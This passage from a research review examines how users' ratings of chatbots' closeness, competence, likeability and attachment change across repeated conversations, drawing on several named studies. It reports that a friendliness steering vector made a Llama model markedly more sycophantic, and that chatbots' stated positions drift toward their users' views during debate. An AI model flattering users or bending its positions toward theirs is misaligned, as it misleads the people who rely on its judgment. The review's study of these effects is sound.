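In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, the partner's answers came either from real people or from PaLM 2, a Google language model that had invented six student characters and answered as them. When the questions were personal and participants believed the partner was human, they felt closer to the AI characters than to the real people (4.48 versus 3.85). After small talk, they felt closer to the real people (4.33 versus 3.82), but that difference was not significant.

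To look for an explanation, the researchers used a program to count references to oneself, emotions and other people, which they treated as signs of self-disclosure. The AI characters' answers to the personal questions scored 38.0 on this index, and the real people's answers scored 32.3. Participants felt closer to partners who scored higher, and disclosed slightly more in return. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back on emotional subjects for fear of how a stranger will react, a risk that doesn't apply to a language model.

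Only six AI characters and six people answered the personal questions, though, and the two sets of answers may have differed in other ways that readers liked. The correlation between the partner's disclosure and closeness was also modest, at 0.24.

Other research suggests that disclosure works only when it suits the conversation. *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which users disclosed more and were more satisfied when chatbots disclosed things about themselves, though these benefits depended on whether the disclosure was relevant and seemed appropriate. In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a robot disclosed either a lot or a little about itself while working on a task with people, and the results were the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suspect that participants did not accept the robot's stories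 about past conversations with other people as real self-disclosure. One participant wanted to know about the robot's own attributes instead of its supposed experiences.

This may be why PaLM 2's invented memories worked so well in Kleinert and colleagues' study. Participants who thought the memories came from a fellow student had no reason to doubt them. The student in our example knows that her chatbot had no childhood, so the same memories could strike her as charming, irrelevant or false.

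### Knowing that the partner is an AI

Kleinert and colleagues tested this in a second study. They told another 170 students that their partner was an AI and showed them the same answers to the personal questions. Half of these students were actually reading answers from real people. The researchers compared this new group with the students from the first study who had answered personal questions and believed their partner was human.

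The AI label lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, but people who thought they were talking to an AI still felt about one point closer at the end than at the beginning. They also wrote less, about 182 words compared with 198, which Kleinert and colleagues take as a sign of lower motivation. People who wrote more felt closer, but either could cause the other, because people who feel distant from a partner have less reason to write at length.

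The paper's full title includes the claim that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", but the evidence for "only" is weaker than the title suggests. The published averages imply that both groups who saw the AI label averaged about 3.7, whether a human or an AI had written the answers, so the AI's advantage does seem to disappear under that label. But the test of whether the label changed that advantage was not significant (p = 0.155), and a larger study might find that some of it remains.

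Hong and colleagues found no effect of the label. In their second experiment, they told about half the participants that the partner was a chatbot, and closeness rose in the same way in both groups. This can be reconciled with the label effect that Kleinert and colleagues found, which was about a quarter of a standard deviation, because an experiment with 53 people would usually miss a difference that small. Some participants in Hong and colleagues' first experiment also guessed that the partner was a chatbot, one of them from its first reply, so participants who were supposed to believe in a human partner may not all have done so.

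The results under an AI label matter most for everyday chatbot use, because users normally know they are talking to an AI. A study that hides the AI measures how people respond to the text, and may overstate how close they would feel to a chatbot they had opened themselves.

### Replies written in advance

Kleinert and colleagues collected all of the partner's answers before the experiment began, so no answer depended on what the participant wrote. People wrote the human answers in a laboratory, and PaLM 2 generated the AI answers in a single session. The website added a waiting room and random pauses to make the conversation seem live, and only six participants were excluded for doubting that it was.

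Closeness therefore rose even though the partner never responded to what participants wrote. It was enough for participants to take turns, read a stranger's answers and believe that the stranger was reading theirs. So a rise in closeness during a chat with a real chatbot does not show that the chatbot's responsiveness caused it. An advantage of the fixed answers is that participants could not have influenced the disclosures they read, whereas in a live chat a warm user may get warmer replies.

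The experiment can't show how much responsiveness would have added, though it might have been a good deal. Psychologists call attentive people who get others to talk about themselves "openers", and *Tailored to you* notes that a responsive, agreeable chatbot can have the same effect. A live chatbot can ask about the grandparent, and one that remembers earlier sessions can ask again next week. But a chatbot can also respond badly. Hong and colleagues' participants complained when their partner agreed with everything.

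A live chatbot's replies also drift towards the user. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people considered controversial questions, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement by a language model, some debated with a chatbot, and some debated with a chatbot that had personal information about them. People's opinions hardly changed, but the position in the chatbot's replies shifted substantially towards theirs. Both sides shifted more when the chatbot had the personal information, and turns in which participants told a personal story were the most likely to bring a change.

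Jiang and colleagues studied opinions, not ratings of the chatbot, but their result complicates any comparison between early and late ratings, because by the end of a debate the chatbot agrees with the user more than it did at the start. If the student argues with her chatbot about whether her flatmate is being unreasonable, it may well have shifted towards her view by the time she fills in the form. She might then rate it as more understanding, or as less sincere. The drift may be pleasant in a single sitting but could affect her differently over weeks.

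## Do users come to see the chatbot as more competent and knowledgeable?

The experiments described so far each took place in one sitting, so they can show what raises a competence rating but not whether it keeps rising. Two studies that asked the same people the same question over days or weeks found different patterns. Among people who asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days, perceived competence rose a little each day. Among companion-app users who talked to a new chatbot once a week, perceived intelligence fell sharply in the second week, then recovered about two-thirds of that loss.

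### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* describes a randomised trial by Google DeepMind researchers in which participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day discussing a set topic with a chatbot. On one day they drew up a blueprint for a healthy relationship, and on another they planned a difficult conversation with someone they knew.

The researchers compared three versions of the chatbot. The control version started each day with no information about the user. The memory version received a running summary of the user's earlier conversations. The survey version received a profile drawn from a questionnaire about the user's life events, personality, politics and hobbies, which participants typically took 26 minutes to fill in before the study. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and the analysis covers 992 of them.

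After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot and the conversation. The researchers analysed the ratings with a mixed-effects model, a standard tool for repeated measurements. Suppose the student always gives chatbots high marks while her flatmate always gives low ones. A plain average would mix this lasting difference with any change in either person's opinion. A mixed-effects model instead gives each person a line with its own height and slope, then estimates each group's average line and how widely individual lines spread around it. If memory made a chatbot seem more competent as the days passed, the memory group's average line would be steeper than the control group's.

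The table gives the average slopes for the control group.

| Rating | Steps on the scale | Change per session |
|---|---|---|
| How competent the chatbot was | 11 | +0.14 |
| How useful it was | 5 | +0.14 |
| Closeness to it | 7 | +0.15 |
| How intimate or deep the conversation was | 7 | +0.11 |
| Willingness to act on its advice | 7 | +0.08 |
| How appropriate its behaviour was | 5 | no change |

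All the increases were statistically significant, but none was large. Perceived competence rose by about 0.56 over the four steps from the first session to the fifth, or roughly a twentieth of the length of its scale. The memory and survey groups' slopes for competence, usefulness and closeness did not differ significantly from these.

Competence ratings did not rise for everybody. The estimated slopes for individual participants varied by more than the average rise. If those slopes follow a bell curve, ratings trended downward for nearly three in ten participants. People who gave high ratings at the start also tended to show smaller increases, perhaps because their ratings had less room to rise.

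The control group's chatbot was the same program on the fifth day as on the first and had no record of the days between, so it could not have become more competent. The group's result must be due to some other change, such as in the topic, the way participants used the chatbot, or their opinion of it.

Ratings of appropriateness stayed flat, whereas a general warming towards the chatbot, or a habit of circling slightly higher numbers each day, should have raised every rating. This is evidence against both explanations, unless most people had rated its behaviour near the top of the scale from the start. The topics of conversation are harder to rule out as an explanation. If everyone discussed them in the order the researchers list them, the week moved from ideals towards practical plans, and a chatbot may seem more useful when there is something definite to plan. However, Kadambi and colleagues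 found that topic affected ratings of closeness and humanlikeness but not competence.

The trial also had no group that skipped the chatbot, and participants first rated its competence after a 20-minute conversation with it. The ratings therefore miss any change from what participants expected before that conversation, and this may well have been the largest change of the week. The straight-line model also can't show a dip followed by a recovery, which matters for the comparison with the weekly study.

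### What memory and a profile changed

Participants noticed the personalisation. On a seven-point measure of how well the chatbot seemed to know them and tailor its replies, the memory group scored 0.80 higher than the control group and the survey group 0.94 higher. But neither group found the chatbot more competent, useful or appropriate than the control group did, or felt closer to it. The groups also did not differ on the five Godspeed likeability questions, which they answered at the end of the week.

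According to Google DeepMind researchers, giving a chatbot access to earlier chats in the *Neural steering vectors* trial had no effect on how likeable or engaging people found it. It did make them more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and to think that AI is conscious.

Personalisation did make participants less willing to act on the chatbot's advice early in the week, when both personalised groups scored a little over a third of a point below the control group on the seven-point scale. The survey group had closed about half the gap by the fifth day. The researchers suggest that advice from a program that already seems to know you can feel presumptuous until you are used to it.

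That may be right for the survey group, but it fits the memory group poorly. On the first day the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember, and it differed from the control version only in its instructions, which told it to include personal details and match the user's tone. The researchers acknowledge that these instructions may explain the difference. Some of the apparent effect of personal data may therefore be an effect of wording.

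People also seem to have shared more personal information with the chatbot that had memory. All three groups rated their conversations as equally intimate, but the researchers also used a language model to count the opinions, feelings, experiences and facts about themselves that people had typed. The count rose in every group and rose faster in the memory group, though the difference in the average count over the week (3.34 against 3.04) narrowly missed significance. People may have told the chatbot with memory more about themselves without noticing.

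To test for over-reliance, the researchers offered participants 10 cents after the last conversation for each physically possible use of a paperclip they listed, up to 20 uses, and a bonus if every answer was valid. An AI assistant in the same window suggested 20 uses, half of them impossible, such as extending a wifi signal or slicing loaves of bread. Neither personalised group accepted significantly more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group accepted more of the possible suggestions, by about half a suggestion on average. The researchers had not planned to test this difference and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

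This result is reassuring about memory, but it doesn't show whether a week of rising competence ratings made people more credulous, because participants did the task only once, at the end, and all of them had spent the week with a chatbot.

Memory may also have affected how people felt about human advisers. By the end of the week, participants in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than they had been at the start, while the survey group stayed as comfortable asking friends and experts. The researchers argue that a chatbot that recites a profile seems machinelike and so a poor substitute for a friend, whereas one that remembers yesterday's conversation seems more like a person. But this doesn't explain why comfort also fell in the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing.

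### A drop in the second week

The Google DeepMind participants came from the general pool of an online research platform, but Hwang and colleagues recruited people who already used Replika or Character.ai, two popular companion apps. These users first rated their own companion on many scales, including the five Godspeed items for perceived intelligence, which the researchers extended from five points to seven. Then 110 of them talked once a week with Study Bot, a plain chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and was instructed to listen, respond and keep its replies under 150 words.

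In the first week, participants rated Study Bot and their own companion equally intelligent. In the second week, they rated Study Bot 0.81 points lower. The gap narrowed to 0.48 in the third week and 0.24 in the fourth, by which time it was no longer statistically significant. Study Bot's raw average fell from 5.55 to 4.75, then rose to 5.07 and 5.30, so it seemed a little less intelligent after four conversations than after one.

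Hwang and colleagues emphasise the recovery, describing it as participants' perceptions converging on their perceptions of their own companions. The significance test is only weak evidence of full convergence, because the margin of error in their table means the gap in the fourth week could be anything from zero to about half a point.

The second-week drop is the more surprising result, and it extended beyond intelligence. On 16 of the 22 scales, Study Bot's ratings moved significantly further that week from those of people's own companions. People also disagreed more about its intelligence than they had a week earlier, with the standard deviation rising from 1.34 to 1.92, probably because some had turned sharply against it while others had not.

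Participants' experience with their own companions may explain the drop in ratings. Those who rated their own companion one point more intelligent than other participants rated theirs also tended to rate Study Bot about half a point higher. Hwang and colleagues conclude that people bring expectations from one AI relationship into the next. On this account, participants credited the new chatbot in the first week with qualities they knew from Replika, then lowered their ratings when it failed to show them, as expectancy violation theory predicts. However, some people rate everything highly, which would produce the same correlation without any carried-over expectations.

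The fall in ratings may also have come from a change in the chatbot. From the second session onwards, the researchers' software gave Study Bot the logs of earlier chats, and its ratings fell in the week this began. It may have used the logs clumsily, for instance by returning to a subject the user had finished with. Every participant had the version with memory, so the study cannot separate the effect of memory from that of a second meeting.

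### When does the gap close?

Hwang and colleagues also fitted a curve to the gap between Study Bot and people's own companions, and used it to estimate when the gap would disappear. For intelligence, the curve is:

gap = 2.542 − 1.874*t* + 0.263*t*²

Here *t* is time, and a negative gap means that Study Bot is behind. The formula gives a lowest point at *t* = 3.6 and a gap of zero at *t* = 5.3. The measured gaps show that these values cannot be weeks, although the researchers' labels for their weekly surveys, T1 to T4, suggest that they are.

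| Week | Measured gap | Curve, if the weeks are *t* = 1 to 4 | Curve, if the weeks are *t* = 2 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | +0.93 | −0.15 |
| 2 | −0.81 | −0.15 | −0.71 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −0.71 | −0.75 |
| 4 | −0.24 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

The curve follows the data reasonably well if the first week is *t* = 2, perhaps because the survey about people's own companions counted as time 1. The low point then falls between the second and third weeks, and the gap closes early in the fifth. If the first week were *t* = 1, the curve would put Study Bot almost a full point ahead at the start and show no recovery by the end.

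Even the corrected date is only a guess, because the curve describes four measurements and the researchers collected no data after the last one. A curve with a squared term that turns upwards rises faster and faster. By the eighth week, this one would put Study Bot seven points ahead of people's own companions, on a scale where the largest possible difference is six.

### Who stopped coming

Only 84 of the 110 participants in Hwang and colleagues' study completed the fourth week. The researchers report that those who were less engaged with Study Bot were more likely to leave. Their leaving would raise the later average ratings even if nobody changed their mind.

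The average rating was 4.75 among 95 people in the second week and 5.30 among 84 people in the fourth. If the 11 who left had averaged 2.5 in the second week, their departure alone would have raised the average to about 5.04, which is roughly half the recovery. Even if all 11 had given the lowest possible rating, the average would have reached only 5.24, so at least some of the people who stayed must have come to think better of the chatbot.

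The statistical model also estimates a recovery of 0.57 points, almost the same as in the raw averages. It accounts for some people rating everything lower than others do, which removes part of the distortion caused by those people dropping out. But it can't correct for people who left because their opinion was still falling.

In the Google DeepMind trial, by contrast, the researchers analysed only the 992 people who completed all five sessions, so a change in who was answering cannot have caused the rise in competence ratings. The rise might still be larger than it would have been if everyone had stayed. But to cancel it out, the ratings of the 108 people who left after the first session would have had to fall by about 1.3 points a session, nine times as fast as the others' rose.

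### Learning to use the chatbot

The control group's users may have become better at using the chatbot over the five days, even if the chatbot didn't improve. After three conversations, for example, a user might know that it gives better advice when she describes an argument with her flatmate in detail, and that she can tell it to stop asking questions. The ratings would then reflect a real gain in usefulness that came from the user's skill.

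A small field study gives some support to the idea that users come to see a chatbot as more competent. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional-support companion called PAIR for 14 days. Participants could turn to it whenever something upset them, and they had 1,093 sessions in total. Over the two weeks, they rated its guidance as increasingly helpful and their messages became shorter. They used it about as often at the end as at the beginning.

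Shorter messages with better results suggest that users had become more practised, but PAIR also kept a record of each person's recurring concerns, corrections and reactions to earlier advice, so users may have written less because the program already had the background. Quan and colleagues had no comparison group without memory and only 19 participants, too few for firm conclusions. Some participants also complained that PAIR forgot their corrections and repeated its advice, so its memory did not always help.

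Familiarity alone could produce the same rise in ratings without any gain in skill. Zajonc's experiments concerned liking, but people may also find a familiar chatbot easier to follow and mistake that ease for competence. The Google DeepMind researchers asked participants how often they already used chatbots and found that adjusting for this left their main results unchanged. Heavy users therefore did not create the overall pattern, but newcomers' ratings may still have risen faster, as expected from Zajonc's logarithmic curve.

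Competence ratings do not always rise. Ho and colleagues found no significant change in perceived intelligence after five short evening chats, and helpfulness ratings stayed stable in the *Neural steering vectors* trial. When competence ratings do rise, the increase is small enough that a modestly sized study could miss it. Neither the single competence question in the Google DeepMind trial nor the average score on the Godspeed scale measures separately whether users come to think that a chatbot knows more.

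### Is the impression correct?

A rising competence rating could mean that users are discovering what the chatbot can do, which is good, or that they are merely getting used to it, which is bad. Researchers would need to score the quality of the chatbot's answers to tell which, and neither the Google DeepMind trial nor Hwang and colleagues' study did so.

The closest test is in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Students answered 30 reasoning questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5 in a single sitting, for about a minute each. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the chatbot argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

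The researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation in one experiment with 123 students, but not in another with 128. Afterwards, students rated on seven-point scales how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation and how often it had been wrong.

| | Always right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would follow its advice, answers revealed | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
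| Would follow its advice, answers not revealed | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| How often it was wrong, answers revealed | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| How often it was wrong, answers not revealed | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Students who saw the answers formed a roughly accurate view of the assistant. Those who did not see them had some sense that the accurate assistant made fewer mistakes, but they could not tell an assistant that was wrong half the time from one that was wrong every time. Their willingness to follow its advice did not differ significantly between the groups.

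In the fifth conversation, students' behaviour distinguished even less between accurate and inaccurate assistants. Without feedback, they adopted the assistant's answer 89 per cent of the time when it had been wrong all four times before, and 90 per cent of the time when it had always been right. With feedback, the figures were 61 and 95 per cent.

The students had been unsure about these fifth questions, which made them easy to persuade. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a third experiment with 420 students, in which the assistant always tried to talk them out of a correct answer they felt confident about. Among those who held conversations and saw the answers, the previously accurate assistant succeeded 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Among those who did not see the answers, the inaccurate assistant succeeded more often, at 48 per cent against 38, but the difference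 was not significant.

Reliance on the assistant also did not grow with exposure alone. In the experiment without feedback, students were about as easy to persuade in the later conversations as in the first. Trust started high and mostly fell when students learned that the assistant had been wrong, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and gain trust as the assistant proved reliable.

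Users can rarely be sure whether relationship advice was good. If the chatbot tells the student to talk to her flatmate about the washing-up on Sunday and the talk goes badly, the advice may have been poor, she may have handled it clumsily, or the flatmate may have been tired. Participants in the Google DeepMind trial had a day between sessions to try something out, so they may have had a little evidence of whether the advice worked. But their competence ratings could have risen in the same small, steady way whether the advice was good or bad.

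Jones and colleagues' students had one session of a few minutes with the assistant and rated it once, so the experiments can't show whether perceived competence would diverge from actual competence over weeks. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that most research on trust in language models relies on set tasks or controlled experiments, and that how trust develops in everyday use is still poorly understood. A study that held a chatbot's accuracy fixed and asked the same people to rate its competence every week, with and without feedback, would fill much of that gap.

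## Do users come to like the chatbot more?

In a 2021 study, Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University tested whether people can become friends with a chatbot. Their 118 participants, mostly students, talked with a chatbot called Mitsuku every other day for three weeks, seven conversations in all, and filled in a questionnaire after each one. Scores for social attraction, which is close to likeability, fell as the conversations went on. So did scores for intimacy, empathy, self-disclosure, the quality of the conversation and Mitsuku's skill at conversing.

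Mitsuku's replies were scripted, so someone who came back every other day probably ran into the same jokes and evasions. Hedonic habituation and expectancy violation both predict that people would like the chatbot less over time. The study can't separate the two explanations, because everyone used the same program on the same schedule.

*A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* gives a more positive picture of the companion app Replika. The researchers interviewed 25 people over 12 weeks and found that relationships with Replika formed gradually, mostly as social penetration theory predicts, though people began confiding in it at very different points. The interviews did not produce a likeability score that can be compared with Mitsuku's. People willing to discuss their Replika for three months may also have been fonder of chatbots to begin with.

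With newer chatbots, likeability stayed flat over five evenings in Ho and colleagues' study, while closeness rose from day to day in the Google DeepMind trial. To find out why liking rises or falls, researchers need to compare versions of a chatbot that differ in a known way, with each person using one version for weeks.

### Turning friendliness up and down

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, met both conditions in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was, meaning how much it joked, simulated emotion, claimed experiences of its own, shared things about itself and showed interest in the user.

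The researchers could have used written instructions to set how friendly the model was, but a user can persuade a model to depart from its instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a less friendly style, models following written instructions dropped about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Over a month, many participants might have pushed their chatbot towards the manner they preferred, and the versions would have become less distinct.

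The researchers instead changed the model's internal workings. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, which the next layer uses as its input. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the model's list at one layer changes what the later layers compute, and therefore what the model writes.

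Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, each pair with one friendly and one reserved reply to the same message. They then trained the vector so that adding it made the friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made the reserved ones more likely. They applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta.

The dose is the number the vector is multiplied by before it is added. The trial used five doses: +1, +0.5, 0 (the unmodified model), −0.5 and −1. In a calibration study, 297 people rated the replies as steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, and about equally coherent at every dose. When simulated users asked the steered model to change its manner, its score changed by less than a quarter of a point.

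The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9 per cent at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6 per cent at +1.5, a range slightly wider than the one used in the trial. People who respond to the friendlier versions may partly be responding to the chatbot's agreement with them.

### Four weeks of weekday conversations

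For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. They asked each person to talk with one version of the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, 20 conversations in all. They also randomly assigned people to talk about either their emotional and personal lives or UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 people who had at least one conversation, 1,820 reached the end, and dropout did not differ noticeably between versions.

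A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session with the chatbot and answered further questions about a month later. Both groups came from the same pool, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to them, so comparisons between one conversation and a month of them provide weaker evidence than comparisons between versions.

After each conversation, participants rated the model from 0 to 100 on three items: dislike to like, boring to engaging, and unhelpful to helpful. The first is also the first item of the Godspeed likeability scale, and the second measures boredom, which that scale does not.

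Averaged over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking models (both positive doses) 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the reserved ones (both negative doses). Ratings peaked at a dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1.

Kirk and colleagues compare the drop to the uncanny valley, and suggest that displays of emotion and claims of lived experience put people off when they go beyond what anyone expects of a machine. Some of Hong and colleagues' participants reacted similarly within a single sitting, finding their partner's positivity excessive. The calibration study makes it unlikely that the strongest dose garbled the replies. Kirk and colleagues tested only five doses, so the true peak could lie anywhere between 0 and +1.

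Commercial chatbots may already be near that dose. The researchers scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same measure and found that the models became more relationship-seeking each year. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of about +0.28.

### What happened by the twentieth conversation

In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking models about 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones. By the twentieth, the gap was about 4 points. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation for the relationship-seeking models and rose by 0.19 for the reserved ones, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the reserved models more engaging.

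Habituation and mere exposure together predict this pattern. The pattern also counts against the idea that people were just tired of the study, since fatigue should have lowered both lines. But the trial can't rule out another explanation, that participants changed what they compared the chatbot with. On the first day, they could only compare it with other chatbots they had used, such as ChatGPT. By the fourth week, they were probably comparing it with how it had been the day before. Ratings made that way will drift towards the middle of the scale even if people's enjoyment doesn't change.

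Those slopes are for engagingness. Kirk and colleagues plot separate likeability slopes for the two kinds of model but do not give their values in the text. They write that the likeability of the relationship-seeking models declined relative to that of the reserved ones, and that first impressions overstate long-term approval particularly for engagingness. It is therefore unsafe to assume that likeability also fell by 0.17 points per conversation.

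Participants initially rated the chatbot 3.9 points more likeable in emotional conversations than in political ones. The gap shrank by 0.20 points per conversation, which would have nearly closed it by the twentieth. Emotional conversations also began 2.6 points ahead on engagingness, but their lead shrank by 0.22 points per conversation, which would have put them about 1.6 points behind by the end.

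The relationship-seeking models scored only 0.2 points higher on helpfulness than the reserved ones, a difference well within the margin of error, and the gap didn't change significantly over the month. Emotional conversations were on average 4.3 points less helpful than political ones, and that gap widened as the weeks passed. This may be because people run out of personal problems that a chatbot can help with sooner than they run out of policies to discuss.

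### Wanting more, liking less

At the end of each week, participants also answered questions about their relationship with the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues' main measure of attachment was how sad people felt that the week's conversations were over. Another measure, perceived understanding, combined how far people felt connected to the chatbot, felt it was aware of their thoughts and feelings, and felt it really understood them. The table compares these ratings with the others, all on scales from 0 to 100.

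| Rating | Relationship-seeking minus reserved models, month average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | +7.4 | Gap fell from about 11 to 4 |
| Likeability | +5.4 | Gap shrank |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) | Gap did not change significantly |
| Sadness at parting | +6.0 | Rose 1.92 a week across all versions, faster with relationship-seeking models |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 | Fell 1.70 a week across all versions, faster with relationship-seeking models |

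People who talked with a friendlier model felt better understood by it throughout the month than the other groups did by theirs. This feeling faded in every group, and fastest among those with the friendlier model, even as they became sadder to stop talking with it.

The topic of conversation affected attachment too. People who discussed personal matters relied on the chatbot more than people who discussed policy, meaning they wanted to bring it their problems or acted on what it told them. This gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth, and the gap in how comfortable people felt sharing personal thoughts grew from 4 points to 9.

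After the last survey, the researchers told participants that the servers were about to shut down, and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Staying took extra time for no extra pay, and 44 per cent stayed. Those who stayed had reported far more sadness at parting than those who left, 65.6 against 35.9.

Some people would say goodbye to any program out of politeness or curiosity, as Nass might have predicted, so the single-session group provides a baseline. The odds of saying goodbye were 2.02 times as high after a month as after one session, but the probability was less than twice as high. If 44 per cent stayed to say goodbye after a month, the ratio implies that about 28 per cent did after one session.

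People didn't simply say goodbye more often to friendlier versions, either. Goodbyes were most common at moderate doses of relationship-seeking, but they were also unusually common with the coldest version, and their frequency did not differ significantly overall between the relationship-seeking and reserved versions. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8 per cent felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other four.

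People who talked to a relationship-seeking model for a month also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who talked to a reserved one. Emotional conversations raised this rating by 7.5 points compared with political ones. A single session had no significant effect on it a month later.

Kirk and colleagues then fitted one trend to each person's liking (likeability and engagingness together) and another to their wanting (sadness at parting), and grouped people by the direction of the two trends.

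| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Added across the rows, these figures show that liking rose for 59 per cent of people and fell for 41 per cent. This is the trial's most direct evidence on whether people come to like a chatbot more. The four groups include everyone, so even a tiny change in someone's ratings is counted as a rise or a fall.

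The researchers thought the 23 per cent of people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less showed signs of dependency. But wanting rose for 68 per cent of people and liking fell for 41 per cent, so about 28 per cent would have had both changes if the two were unrelated. The actual share was lower, which means that liking and wanting tended to move together.

The comparison between versions is stronger evidence because people were randomly assigned to them. The mismatched pattern was about four percentage points more common among people who talked with a relationship-seeking model than among those who talked with a reserved one, or one extra person in every 23. Among people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional conversations, it was one extra person in every 11.

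Similarly, people with poorer social health at the start found the chatbot less engaging, but were more inclined to seek AI companionship afterwards. Thibaut and Kelley's account would predict this for people with few alternatives.

### Wellbeing and friendship

Any benefit of the relationship-seeking models that the likeability ratings missed might have appeared in people's wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues gave participants established questionnaires on depression and anxiety, loneliness, social connectedness and general wellbeing before and after the month, and combined the answers into two scores, emotional health and social health. Relationship-seeking models made no detectable difference to either. For emotional health, the margin of error ran from −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations, narrow enough to rule out all but a very small effect.

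After a month, people who discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, the policy debaters had improved, while the emotional group was about the same. The researchers therefore suggest that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

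These comparisons show that a friendly chatbot did no more for wellbeing than a cold one, but they don't compare either with having no chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people spent 10 minutes a day for 21 days either texting with a companion chatbot or, as a control, playing word games. The chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had affected their social lives more, but they were also the ones who had most wanted to connect with others.

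Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood just after a conversation by about 3 points more than reserved models did, but this boost also shrank over the month.

One of the largest effects was on how people described the chatbot. On a scale from tool to friend, those with relationship-seeking models placed it about 14 points nearer to friend, although the average participant still saw it as a tool. This difference was already there when the researchers first asked, at the end of the first week, and didn't change significantly afterwards. People seem to have decided within the first week what kind of thing they were talking to, while their enjoyment of it kept changing.

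After a month with a relationship-seeking model, people also rated AI assistants in general about 11 points higher for seeming conscious than people who had talked with a reserved model. The difference was about 5 points when they rated whether AI really is conscious, and most people remained sceptical.

### Is it dependency?

The trial's researchers call this pattern a decoupling of liking from wanting, the split that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction. But a much more ordinary process could produce it. Novelty fades in any relationship, and people who no longer find a friend exciting after two years may still miss him more than they would have after two weeks.

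Kirk and colleagues consider this explanation but argue that in a healthy human relationship, mutual understanding deepens as the excitement fades, whereas their participants felt less and less understood and their wellbeing did not improve.

The answer is reasonable but not decisive. Perceived understanding fell in every condition, including among people who debated NHS reform with a program designed to be cold. It may have fallen for the same reason as engagingness, because apt replies impress people less after they have seen many of them. The trial also had no group that talked with a human stranger for ten minutes every weekday, so nobody knows whether perceived understanding would have grown over four weeks of those conversations. It is also unclear whether they would have improved scores on a depression questionnaire.

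The rise in sadness is also hard to interpret because it came mainly from the fourth week, when people faced losing the chatbot for good, so the question about sadness meant something different than it had in the first three weeks. Some of the sadness may have been about the study ending, since participants were being paid and 93 per cent said they had enjoyed taking part. That would explain a rise in all groups, but not why people with relationship-seeking models were sadder on average.

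Even the extra four percentage points of users with a mismatched pattern could have an innocent explanation. A charming chatbot's appeal has further to fall, so more of its users will come to like it less. If it also makes people fonder of it, more of them will be sad to leave, and the same person can feel both.

Clinical definitions of attachment are stricter than either measure in the trial. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots. They found that none of this evidence amounted to true attachment or a distinct addiction. In attachment theory, a person with a true attachment stays close to the other party, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore, and suffers when separated. Kirk and colleagues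 measured suffering on separation directly, and their questions about reliance came close to measuring whether people turn to the chatbot in distress.

Problematic use requires a loss of control, a habit that crowds out the rest of life, or persistence despite harm. The trial could hardly have detected any of these, because the researchers scheduled one short conversation per weekday and paid people to keep to it. They report that participants showed no explicit harm, and say any damage from heavy use would more likely come from what it displaces. They also note that, unlike the usual pattern in addiction, the strongest dose put people off.

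The firmest finding is only that a month with a friendlier chatbot made people more interested in AI companionship than a month with a reserved one, even though the friendlier chatbot became less engaging over that month. A longer trial, in which people could open the chatbot whenever they liked, would be needed to show whether that interest leads to use and whether that use replaces anything else.

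### Training on first impressions

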